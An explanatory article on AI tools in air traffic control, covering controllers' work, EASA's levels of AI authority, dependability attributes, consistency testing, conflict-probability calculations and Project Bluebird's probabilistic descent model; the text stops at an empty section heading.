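# Dependable AI in air traffic control: consistent performance under uncertainty and controllers' reliance on it

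## Controllers' work and the AI tools that support it

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft safely apart and moves them in an orderly flow between airports. Licensed air traffic controllers work alone or in small teams, each in an assigned block of airspace called a sector. Tower controllers handle the runways, approach controllers handle the airspace around an airport, and en route controllers handle the high sectors in between, where airliners cruise and do most of their climbing and descending. All of them work from predictions, because a cruising jet covers about eight nautical miles a minute and it is too late to act once two aircraft are close.

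Computers have helped with those predictions for decades. More recently, developers have begun to build such software with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from recorded data, such as past flights, instead of a programmer writing them. Some of the newer tools also propose an instruction or carry out a task, while older ones only display information. How much a controller can leave to these tools depends on what the job involves.

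### Work in an en route sector

An en route controller watches a radar display showing the position, level and speed of each aircraft, and works out where each will be in several minutes. If two aircraft seem likely to come too close, the controller issues a clearance, which is an instruction or permission such as a new heading or level. The pilot reads the clearance back and follows it.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first course for trainees at NATS, the UK's air navigation provider. The five-month course includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector named Medway. Instructors grade trainees on safety, but also on controlling technique, planning, coordination, communication and "human factors", which includes resilience after a mistake.

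Controllers coordinate with neighbouring sectors by agreeing on a transfer point and level for every aircraft, and they must then deliver the aircraft as agreed. These agreements constrain all their other decisions, because a turn or descent that resolves a conflict but delivers the aircraft at the wrong level passes the problem to the next sector.

In busy sectors, two people usually split the work. The tactical controller watches the radar and talks to the pilots. The planner looks further ahead, at aircraft that have not yet entered the sector, and negotiates their entry and exit levels with controllers in neighbouring sectors so that fewer conflicts reach the tactical controller. When traffic is light, one person may do both jobs.

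### Keeping two aircraft apart

The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. On the NATS course, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft that are closer than both limits have lost separation, which counts as a safety event even if they were never near colliding.

Suppose two airliners fly at the same level on tracks that cross at right angles, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. If they reach the crossing point *T* minutes apart, their closest distance is 8*T*/√2 nautical miles. A gap of one minute gives about 5.7 nautical miles, which satisfies the rule. But if the wind differs from the forecast and the second aircraft flies 10 knots faster than predicted over its last 11 minutes, it arrives about 13 seconds early. The closest distance shrinks to about 4.4 nautical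 miles, and the aircraft lose separation even though no one made a mistake.

Controllers learn not to depend on gaps of that kind. The technique that Carvell and colleagues describe aims for ensured separation, a state in which the minima will still hold without further instructions from the controller, even if events differ slightly from the forecast. For the crossing pair, the controller can put one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other, after which an error in speed no longer matters. If one of them needs to climb through the other's level, the controller can first turn the other aircraft to pass behind it. Both solutions use extra fuel or add distance, and much of a controller's skill lies in finding one that keeps these small while still ensuring separation. An AI tool that proposed the one-minute gap would meet the minimum if the forecast held, but it would fail an instructor's assessment.

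### The tools in use

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US study of automation, identified four weaknesses in skilled controllers, which were difficulty noticing rare and unexpected events, a tendency to see what they expect, difficulty projecting complex paths forward in space and time, and difficulty holding information in working memory. It also judged that people could clearly outdo automation at solving unfamiliar problems and negotiating with pilots and colleagues.

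The main tools help controllers predict where aircraft will be and notice possible conflicts. A trajectory predictor calculates an aircraft's future position over time from its flight plan, its latest radar position, a performance model for its type and a wind forecast. Conflict detection then compares the predicted paths pair by pair and flags any two aircraft that may lose separation within a set time. Short-term alerts cover the next couple of minutes and give the tactical controller a last warning. Medium-term tools cover perhaps 20 minutes, which suits the planner better, but predictions that far ahead are less precise.

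Climbs and descents are hard to predict because the ground system usually does not know an aircraft's weight or exactly how the pilot intends to fly the manoeuvre. Machine learning has an obvious use here. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes predicting climb and descent rates among the worked examples in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute wrote that no existing system automates the controller's decisions, and that operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest how to act. The closest example they gave was ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic. It was not yet in operation and used heuristics rather than recent AI methods. NATS is well placed to judge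 because it runs the UK's en route control, but Project Bluebird, its partnership with Exeter and the Turing Institute, is also developing AI agents to automate these decisions.

Taken literally, the statement was already a little too broad. Arrival manager systems, long used at large airports, give controllers a landing order and the amount of time each aircraft should lose or gain. A newer exception is the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI system, which suggests routes around congestion. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported that controllers still make the final decision. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reported that the agency is now extending the system to all 22 of its control centres. Both kinds of system manage the flow of traffic. The January description still appears to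 hold for keeping two particular aircraft apart.

Some research tools do suggest solutions. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports a trial in which eight controllers tried a digital assistant for resolving en route conflicts. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for control towers that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. In its example, one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off, and a third to land after that. The third flies faster than expected, leaving too little time for the take-off, so the assistant moves the third aircraft's landing ahead of it. The new order appears on the controller's electronic strips, the on-screen labels that represent each flight, and the controller can ask to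 see the reason.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications into levels because a tool that predicts a climb rate needs very different evidence from one that issues a clearance. The levels depend on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The 2024 concept paper defines Levels 1 to 3 but gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. The agency's current scheme, presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026), also has a Level 0 for AI with no direct user and no link to a decision.

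| Level | What the AI does | Controller's authority | Air traffic control example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Not affected | Sorting incident reports for later study |
| 1A, augmentation | Adds to the information the controller sees | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between courses of action | Full | Suggesting a runway order |
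| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the controller's direction, on a fixed division of work | Full | Handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point, unless the controller intervenes |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and renegotiates the division of work as it goes | Partial | Doing some en route tasks alone, in step with the controller's workload |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting | Managing drone traffic over a city under human oversight |
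| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts with no person in the operation | None | The same drone service with nobody watching |

The examples illustrate the definitions and are not classifications issued by EASA. Those in the higher rows are more ideas than products. The Level 2B example is based on *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, a Swedish proposal by Lundberg, Klang and colleagues prompted by rising traffic and an expected staff shortage. The supervised drone manager is one of the cases Kirwan and colleagues are studying. Guidance for Level 3 reached the draft stage only in June, when EASA (2026) opened a new issue of its concept paper for comment.

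The important change between Levels 1 and 2 is who carries out the decision. At Level 1, the controller decides and acts with the AI's support. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the controller watches and can intervene in any of them. But this shifts the controller's work towards monitoring for rare errors, which the National Research Council lists first among human weak points. EASA now states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

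A system's level is also fixed by the most it can do and does not change with what it is doing at a given moment. An applicant in doubt has to assume the higher level. The scheme applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so it would not cover an automatic handover written in conventional code.

The levels do not account for how uncertain an action's consequences are, which the National Research Council had made its main limit on automation. The Council used a ten-step scale, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and argued that the more uncertain a task is, the lower on the scale its automation should stay. Handing an aircraft to another controller has easily predictable results, but sending a clearance does not, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. Systems that automate these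 two tasks could both sit at Level 2A, though the one that sends clearances would need much more justification.

### From tool to team

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", though at Level 2A the AI is still much like a tool. It helps the controller reach the controller's own goal, with a division of work that the designers settled in advance. At Level 2B, the controller and the AI are a team in the full sense. They pursue a shared goal, keep a common picture of the traffic and reassign tasks between them in real time, so each must be able to tell the other what it is doing and why. EASA uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, though it acknowledges that an AI system represents the situation without being aware of it.

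If the controller overrides the order suggested by the runway assistant, an assistant that works as a plain tool may keep recommending the old sequence. Kirwan and colleagues worked through such cases and concluded that the assistant has to adapt to what the controller does, and that the controller has to keep track of what the assistant is doing. Keeping track is hardest when a new controller takes over in the middle of a resequencing and must understand the current order at once.

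European planners expect automation to reach teaming and then go further. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, part of the European plan for modernising air traffic management, describes four successive roles for controllers. They first choose among options, then review a solution that automation has worked out, then decide which aircraft automation should guide, and finally safeguard a system that runs by itself. These roles correspond to levels 1 to 4 on the roadmap's own scale, which does not match EASA's. The planners expect Europe to be at level 0 in 2030, level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045.

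People building the tools are more reserved. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, gathered concerns from 20 practitioners in JARVIS, the European project behind the conflict-resolution trial. The practitioners described their current products as "a clever tool delivering information" and saw several steps between that and a teammate. One asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" Their comments covered thirteen topics. Designing the interaction around the human user came up most often, 15 times, while sharing tasks, an important part of teaming, came up only four times. These counts are weak evidence because they come from a 25-minute session at one project's board meeting, and the participants included managers and communications staff. Still, the general picture agrees with Kirwan and colleagues, who wrote that AI in aviation could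 so far be seen as "just more automation", with the human still firmly in command.

For a controller on shift, the label on an AI tool matters less than how much checking the tool requires. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that an operator who trusts an AI too little may be worse off than without it, because they do the original task and inspect the AI's work as well. Some outputs are much harder to check than others. If a tool flags a conflict, the controller can assess it by looking at the two aircraft. But when it flags nothing, the only way to confirm that there are no conflicts is to compare every pair of aircraft again, and 20 aircraft make 190 pairs.

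EASA makes a related distinction for AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool must be qualified to a standard that rises with the risk. Most of the benefit to a controller comes from using output without that verification. What must be true of a tool before a controller can stop checking each output?

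## What it means for an AI tool to be dependable

Computer engineers defined dependability long before machine learning reached air traffic control. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define it as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). The word "justifiably" is important because a controller may trust a tool because a colleague likes it, or distrust it after one bad shift. Under this definition, the tool is dependable only if there is good evidence that it will do its job.

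Every system fails sometimes, so the same paper also defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". To use this definition as a test of a tool, someone must first decide how many failures are acceptable, and of what kind.

Pham, Ali and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*. They say a dependable AI system works consistently and accurately "under all conditions", so that controllers can trust it without constant oversight. This describes well what controllers would gain, but nobody can test a tool under all conditions. Pham and colleagues also recommend a backup conflict detector that uses a different algorithm or data source, which makes sense only if the main one can fail. The 2004 test is more practical because it compares a tool with a stated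 limit.

### How a tool fails

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between a fault (the cause of a problem), an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (incorrect service to the user). Suppose a trajectory predictor assumes that a heavily loaded airliner is light. The wrong weight is the fault, and the predicted climb, which is too steep, is the error. If no other aircraft is near, the controller never notices. But if another aircraft is crossing overhead, the tool may predict that the airliner will already be well above it and miss a real conflict, which is a failure. The same software can fail more often as traffic grows, because more of its errors involve a second aircraft.

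A tool can also meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes the job badly. For example, a requirement that covers only the separation minimum in the forecast wind allows solutions that do not ensure separation.

Failures without a warning are the most troublesome. If a conflict detector shows a warning that it has lost its radar data, the controller goes back to comparing aircraft by eye. Without that warning, the controller sees an empty conflict list, which looks the same as the list for a sector with no conflicts. A simple protection is to display the time of the last complete check. A failure can also affect some users and not others. If the planner's screen shows an alert and the tactical controller's does not, the planner may assume that the tactical controller is already dealing with it.

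### The five attributes

Dependability combines five attributes, and a tool can do well on some of them and badly on others.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example of a failure in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The conflict detector is down when the morning traffic arrives |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It runs all day but drops a pair of aircraft from its list now and then |
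| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences | It suggests a descent through the level of an aircraft just below |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | A corrupted file changes the separation minimum from 5 nautical miles to 3 |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo changes and repairs | Engineers cannot correct the climb rate of one aircraft type without upsetting the others |

Availability and reliability are easy to confuse. A tool that drops out for one second every ten minutes is available 99.8% of the time, yet it interrupts the controller six times an hour. A tool that breaks down only once a year, for eight hours, is available 99.9% of the time, but the sector needs a plan for those eight hours.

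An AI tool's availability can depend on equipment far from the tool itself. On 13 November 2026, a flood of data on the Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications network disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the agency halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Even a perfect AI conflict detector would have been of little use without radar data. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely, partly because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. By stopping departures, the agency gave up availability to protect safety, two attributes that Avižienis and colleagues list among those that can conflict.

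The same event was a failure of maintainability. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress a contractor's technician had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre line. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Either way, work at one site in Arkansas disrupted most of the country's en route centres. There is no evidence that AI caused the disruption. Neither explanation involves AI, although the US Homeland Security Secretary had suggested that AI could be playing a role in that month's run of technology failures, as Vasile reported in *Mullin* (2026).

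### Accuracy, robustness, predictability and trustworthiness

A tool can be accurate overall without being dependable. Of the terms people often confuse with dependability, accuracy is the most tempting because it gives a single number. Imagine a tool that must detect 1,000 conflicts in a year, 950 in fair weather and 50 during storms. It detects 945 of the fair-weather conflicts and 35 of the storm conflicts, so it is 98% accurate overall. But in storms it misses three conflicts in ten, just when pilots are leaving their planned routes and the controller has the least time to check. The tool might be dependable if controllers used it only in fair weather, but it is not dependable for year-round use, even though including storms lowers its accuracy only from 99.5% to 98%.

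Predictability can matter more to a controller than accuracy. Suppose one tool always predicts that climbing aircraft will reach their level 30 seconds earlier than they do. Another is wrong by up to a minute in either direction, with errors that average zero. Controllers who know about the fixed error can add 30 seconds and use the result. With the other tool, they have to allow a minute either way for every climb. The developers should still remove the fixed error. Until they do, a controller who is new to the tool or very busy may forget to add the 30 seconds.

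Robustness is narrower than dependability. Avižienis and colleagues use the word to mean dependability against faults from outside the system, such as bad input data. *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Torsi, Bonelli et al., 2025) describes it as resistance to known or expected errors, and reserves "resilience" for adapting to unforeseen events. A tool that copes well with missing radar returns could be called robust, but it would not be dependable if a programming mistake made it hide conflicts whenever an aircraft levelled off halfway through a climb.

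Trustworthiness is close to a synonym for dependability. Avižienis and colleagues found the two concepts essentially equivalent in their goals, although "trustworthy AI" in policy documents often covers fairness and privacy too. Their 2004 paper defines trust separately, as "accepted dependence", which may be unthinking or even unwilling. A controller who has no alternative to a tool therefore trusts it in this sense, regardless of their opinion of it. Research on people and automation usually calls that reliance, and keeps "trust" for the expectation that the tool will help.

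### Four kinds of consistency

Controllers can learn how a tool behaves only if it behaves consistently. But "consistent" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test. The figures in these tests are illustrative.

The most basic requirement is repeatability, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Some AI systems choose their answers partly at random, and even a fixed model can give slightly different results if parallel processors add numbers in a different order. Developers can replay a recorded hour of traffic many times and count how often the advice differs. If one replay in 100 gave different advice, the chance of 300 identical replays would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 identical replays are fairly good evidence that the advice differs less than 1% of the time, at least for that hour of traffic.

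Small changes in the input should also produce only small changes in the output. Radar positions and speeds are never exact, so a tool should not give a very different answer because an aircraft appears a tenth of a mile further on. If two airliners cross at right angles at 480 knots, a one-second change in the time between their arrivals at the crossing point changes their true closest distance by about 0.09 nautical miles. If the tool's predicted distance jumps by 2 miles after such a change, something is wrong with the model. Developers can search for these jumps by testing the tool on recorded traffic with many tiny changes.

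This test suits the predicted distance better than the alert, because an alert with a cut-off at 5 miles will appear at 4.99 and disappear at 5.01 even if the predicted distance changes smoothly.

An alert that depends on a fixed cut-off can flicker, because the tool may update its advice whenever new radar data arrive. Suppose the predicted distance between two aircraft is right at the cut-off, and random error puts it on either side equally often. If the radar updates every six seconds and the errors are independent, the alert will appear or disappear about five times a minute. Developers can measure this flicker by counting reversals for each pair, leaving out those that follow a new clearance or a real change in an aircraft's path. They can reduce it by requiring three detections in a row before the tool shows an alert, but this delays every warning by at least 12 seconds, in which a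 cruising jet covers 1.6 nautical miles.

Finally, a tool should behave much the same after a software update. Suppose the old version missed 20 conflicts in a test set of 1,000, and the retrained version misses 15, ten of which the old version caught. The new version misses fewer conflicts overall, but controllers now face ten misses in places where they have learned not to expect them. The useful measure is the number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which developers can find by running both on the same archive of traffic. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of repeat check "nonregression verification". Controllers would need to hear about the changes before the new version goes live, since their experience of the old one no longer fully applies.

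None of this makes a tool good. A conflict detector that never raised an alert would pass all four tests perfectly.

### A sample requirement

Before engineers can test the definition, a buyer has to state how often and how severely the tool may fail, and the conditions in which it will be used. The table does this for an imaginary tool that warns a tactical controller about conflicts in an en route sector. A conflict here means two aircraft that would lose separation within ten minutes if neither received a new clearance. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

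| Property | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | At most 1 conflict in 1,000 gets no alert, or gets one less than 2 minutes before loss of separation |
| False alerts | At most 1 alert in 4 concerns a pair that would have passed at least 8 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart anyway |
| Warning time | At least 5 minutes in 95% of conflicts |
| Advice stability | At most one reversal per pair in 10 minutes, unless an aircraft gets a new clearance or leaves its expected path |
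| Availability | 99.99% of the time that the sector is open, with a visible warning within 10 seconds of any outage |
| Declared limits | The tool meets every figure above separately in each listed type of weather and traffic, and marks any aircraft outside those conditions |

The false-alert threshold is 8 nautical miles rather than the legal minimum of 5 because a controller who wants to ensure separation would probably act on two aircraft heading for a gap of 5.5. An alert about them is useful even though they would have stayed legally apart.

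Buyers also need to check what a false-alert rate is a percentage of. Suppose the tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft in an hour, correctly flags the two that are in conflict, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The supplier can truthfully report a false-alert rate of 1%, but the controller sees about ten false alerts and two real ones, so about five in six alerts are false. Raising the threshold for an alert would remove some of the false ones, but it would usually increase the number of missed conflicts.

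An availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of outage a year in a sector that never closes. The Federal Aviation Administration set a much stricter limit for its Advanced Automation System, a huge project to replace its control-room computers. It initially allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, then changed the limit to five minutes in a new contract in 1994. Avižienis and colleagues use the case as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, which can raise costs until a project fails. The project wasted $1.5 billion, though they do not attribute the whole loss to the outage requirement.

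Declaring a tool's limits keeps good results in fair weather from hiding bad results in storms. EASA calls the conditions in which an AI component is designed to work its operational design domain. Listing these conditions in a manual is not enough. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that a system should communicate its limitations when they matter instead of leaving them to a terms-of-use document.

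A tool that misses one conflict in 1,000 may be dependable enough to back up controllers who scan the traffic themselves, but far from dependable enough to replace their scanning. In a sector with ten conflicts an hour, it would miss one about every 100 hours. Across 50 such sectors, it would miss one every two hours. If controllers still scan and independently spot 99 conflicts in 100, they and the tool will both miss only one conflict in 100,000. If they stop scanning, undetected conflicts become 100 times as common, even though the tool has not changed. The real difference would probably be smaller, because conflicts that are hard for software to detect are often hard for people too.

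### Dependability as everyday work

Researchers who watch controllers at work instead describe a dependable service as something the people in the room produce every day, partly by working around the weaknesses of their tools. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two UK operations rooms and several training sessions, and held discussions with instructors and 12 controllers. They build on Voss and colleagues, who studied how people live with systems that are "more or less dependable" and treated dependability as "a practical, day-to-day matter".

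One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for an aircraft due to climb "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another judged 90% of what a tool does to be "spot on" and had learned where to be cautious with the rest. Both could be true of the same tool, since software can be right about nearly every pair of aircraft and still be wrong about half of those it flags. Controllers also swap tips, and different shift teams use the same tools in different ways. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that the work is safe even though the tools are not fully dependable. They also conclude that AI tools need not be perfect if controllers know their "trust contours", meaning that they can recognise when to be wary of them.

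The study is small and has no data on incidents or on how often these workarounds fail, so it cannot separate the effect of the controllers' skill with the tools from that of other protections, such as short-term alerts or colleagues who notice a problem. A good safety record can also mislead. Torsi and colleagues give the example of NASA, which became overconfident after 17 years of space shuttle missions without a death, then lost Columbia in 2003.

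The engineering view and the field studies mostly describe different systems. A requirement like the one above applies to the tool, and it lets a buyer reject a bad product before any controller has to use it. Field studies cover the whole control room, where a mediocre tool can be part of a very dependable service. Avižienis and colleagues intend their definitions to be relevant to systems like this, which include people and organisations. In their terms, a controller who ignores a spurious alert provides fault tolerance, which means preventing a fault from becoming a failure of the service.

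But that kind of fault tolerance takes attention, which an AI tool is supposed to save. It also works much better for false alerts than for missed conflicts, because a controller can look at a false alert, dismiss it and remember the pattern, while a missed conflict leaves nothing on the screen to dismiss. Controllers who no longer compare the aircraft themselves cannot learn from experience where the tool misses conflicts, so evidence about those misses has to exist before controllers stop making the comparisons.

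## Performing consistently when trajectories are uncertain

A conflict detector can work as designed and still miss a conflict because one of the aircraft flies differently from the prediction. Better programming cannot remove such failures, but designers can estimate how far aircraft tend to stray from their predicted paths and build tools whose alerts and advice remain reliable across that range.

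### What makes a flight path uncertain

Wind is the most familiar cause of trajectory uncertainty. If the headwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, an aircraft covers 10 fewer nautical miles in an hour. Weight matters too, especially in a climb, because a heavy aircraft gains height more slowly.

Descents are harder to predict than climbs because procedures for them differ between airlines and airspaces. In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) checked how much of the variation in descents was due to aircraft weight. They ran a standard performance model across the full range of Boeing 737-800 weights, and real 737-800 descents still varied more than the simulated ones.

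Pilots also make trajectories uncertain. They may mishear an instruction or take longer than expected to begin a turn, and a clearance to descend "when ready" lets them choose when to start descending.

Other events disturb a whole sector at once. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists bad weather, equipment failures, strikes, in-flight emergencies and military use of airspace. Supervisors know about some disruptions in advance, such as scheduled maintenance, and can plan around them.

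Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent variability, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Gusts are inherently variable, while the airline knows an aircraft's weight but the ground system usually doesn't have it. The two kinds need different remedies. The aircraft could send its weight in a data message, but only a safety margin protects against a gust. The classification also depends on who is predicting. A pilot who plans to start descending in two minutes is certain of the timing, but it looks random to the controller.

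A machine-learning tool's predictions can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few examples. Hodgkin's team had data on 41,011 descents by 737-800s but only 257 by the Beechcraft King Air 200, a small turboprop.

### The probability of a conflict

Suppose two airliners fly at the same level on tracks that cross at right angles, and the tool predicts that they will pass 8 nautical miles apart. Give this distance a sign, positive if the second aircraft passes behind the first and negative if it passes in front. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the aircraft lose separation when the true value falls between −5 and 5. The probability is

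P = Φ((5 − μ)/σ) − Φ((−5 − μ)/σ)

where μ is the predicted distance, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With μ = 8 and σ = 2, this is Φ(−1.5) − Φ(−6.5), or about 7%. With σ = 4, it is Φ(−0.75) − Φ(−3.25), or about 23%. The predicted distance is the same in both cases, so a tool that displays only "8 miles" hides a threefold difference in risk.

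The error grows as the tool looks further ahead. Suppose each aircraft's average ground speed differs from the forecast by a random amount with a standard deviation of 12 knots. The standard deviation of each aircraft's position along its track is then 2 miles after 10 minutes and 4 miles after 20. If two aircraft cross at right angles at equal speeds, the miss distance changes by the difference between their position errors divided by √2, so it has the same standard deviation as each position if the errors are independent. The 8-mile gap therefore carries a 7% risk when the tool looks 10 minutes ahead and a 23% risk at 20 minutes.

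The errors are not always independent. Two aircraft following each other along the same track meet much the same unexpected headwind, so most of the resulting error cancels out in the predicted distance between them. A tool that treated the errors as independent would overestimate the risk.

Assuming a bell curve can be a more serious problem, because real errors are occasionally very large. For a predicted gap of 12 miles with σ = 2, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 4,300. If one encounter in 50 instead has σ = 8, perhaps because a pilot responds very late, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 270. Whether a system meets a requirement to miss no more than one conflict in 1,000 depends heavily on these rare cases, which also have the least data.

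### Choosing an alert threshold

A tool has to turn its prediction into a decision to alert or not. The table shows how often prediction errors would make the tool miss a pair of aircraft that will actually pass 4 miles apart, or flag a pair that will actually pass 9 miles apart.

| Alert if the predicted gap is below | Conflict missed, σ = 2 | Harmless pair flagged, σ = 2 | Conflict missed, σ = 4 | Harmless pair flagged, σ = 4 |
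|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 31% | 2% | 41% | 16% |
| 7 miles | 7% | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| 9 miles | 1% | 50% | 11% | 50% |

Raising the threshold trades missed conflicts against false alerts. Better prediction reduces both, at least for the two lower thresholds. No threshold makes the less accurate tool as good as the more accurate one. The number of false alerts also affects how seriously controllers take the next alert.

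An alert based on probability can switch on and off near its threshold, just like one based on distance. Suppose the tool alerts whenever the probability of a conflict exceeds 20%, and σ is 4 miles. A predicted gap of 8 miles gives a probability of 23% and triggers an alert, but a gap of 8.5 miles gives 19% and does not. If two aircraft are crossing at right angles at 480 knots, a change of about five seconds in one aircraft's arrival time changes the gap by that half mile. Designers can reduce the switching by using two thresholds, so that an alert appears at 20% but disappears only below 10%. However, some alerts then stay on the screen after the risk has fallen.

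Some changes are correct, though. If the predicted gap stays at 8 miles from 20 minutes before the crossing to 10 minutes before it, the risk falls from 23% to 7%. The alert disappears because the tool can now predict more precisely, even though no one has issued a clearance. A controller who sees only the alert disappear may reasonably mistake this for a fault.

Suggested solutions can change more drastically than alerts. Suppose turning one aircraft left adds 4.0 miles to its route, and turning the other right adds 4.1. A tool that always picks the shorter detour will recommend the first turn, but a small change in the wind could make it recommend the second. The controller would then have to rethink the whole plan, even though the two solutions are almost equally good. A tool can avoid this by keeping its first suggestion until another is better by a set margin, as long as the first is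 still safe.

### Project Bluebird's trajectory model

Better alerts need a realistic estimate of how much trajectories vary. The usual starting point is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), Eurocontrol's performance model, which calculates a single path from standard values for each aircraft type. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* that BADA's predictions feed iFACTS, one of the tools that UK controllers use. Project Bluebird's model keeps BADA's physics but replaces some of the standard values with a range learned from radar data.

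At the centre of BADA is an equation for energy:

(T − D)V = m(g dh/dt + V dV/dt)

Here T is thrust, D is drag, V is true airspeed, m is mass, h is altitude and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side is the power left over after drag, and the right side is the rate at which the aircraft gains height and speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and both sides are usually negative. Hodgkin and colleagues built the descent model in six steps:

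1. They collected 116,066 descents over England and Wales from July to September 2019, covering 13 aircraft types. The radar data included each aircraft's altitude, airspeed and rate of descent.
2. They rearranged BADA's equations to find the drag that would have produced each observed descent. Because they kept the mass at its standard value, this "drag" also absorbs the effect of an unusually heavy or light aircraft.
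3. They described each flight's drag and airspeed as curves that change with altitude, then reduced every curve to an average curve plus a few standard shapes in different amounts. These shapes captured 80% of the variation.
4. They fitted a probability distribution to those amounts, including how they vary together, since an aircraft's speed and drag are related.
5. They drew new amounts at random and rebuilt the curves. They discarded any curve that fell below 95% of the lowest value seen at that altitude or rose above 105% of the highest. For most models, this removed about 7% of draws.
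6. They put the remaining curves back into BADA and solved for the descent, which took about five thousandths of a second.

Repeating the last two steps gives thousands of plausible descents for one aircraft. A conflict detector could count how many of them bring the aircraft too close to another, without assuming a bell curve.

The project uses the model in a simulation of London's en route airspace, which Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The project trains and tests AI agents in this simulation. If every simulated 737 descended identically, an agent could learn to depend on those exact paths and then perform poorly with real traffic. The simulation also gives the agents a wind forecast, but not the true wind that moves the aircraft.

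Pepper and colleagues compared the model's single most likely prediction with BADA's for 737-800s that descended during one week in July 2019. The model's average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, 27% lower than BADA's 23.0. Its average error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009. Even so, an error of 566 feet per minute that lasts two minutes puts an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, which is more than the vertical separation minimum.

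Hodgkin and colleagues reported a much larger improvement. BADA's error in the time to reach the bottom of the descent, averaged over the aircraft types, was 166 seconds, compared with 16 to 23 seconds for the three versions of their model. But they measured how well each model matched the average descent, while the July test compared predictions with individual flights, which differ from one another even when the average is predicted perfectly. Controllers have to separate individual aircraft, so the smaller improvement is more relevant.

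Conditions in the July test were also easier than in a control room. Both models used winds reconstructed from later observations, so forecast errors did not affect the results. The test week also came from the same summer as the data Hodgkin and colleagues used to develop their method.

The newer approach is not always more accurate than BADA. *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (2023), which covers an earlier version for climbs, reports that BADA had the smaller average timing error in 6 of 30 comparisons. For 737-800s climbing to 25,000 feet, BADA's error was 1.5 seconds and the new model's was 8.0. When they climbed to 32,500 feet, BADA's error was 30.4 seconds and the new model's was 17.8. For the Airbus A330-300 at that height, the errors were 265 seconds for BADA and 13 for the new model.

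The descent model has gaps that matter for safety. It covers only descents above 15,000 feet that controllers have not restricted. It also fails to reproduce some unusual 737-800 descents that begin slowly and then steepen. An aircraft that descends like this stays high for longer than expected, so it could be at the same level as another aircraft that it should already be below.

### Ensured separation

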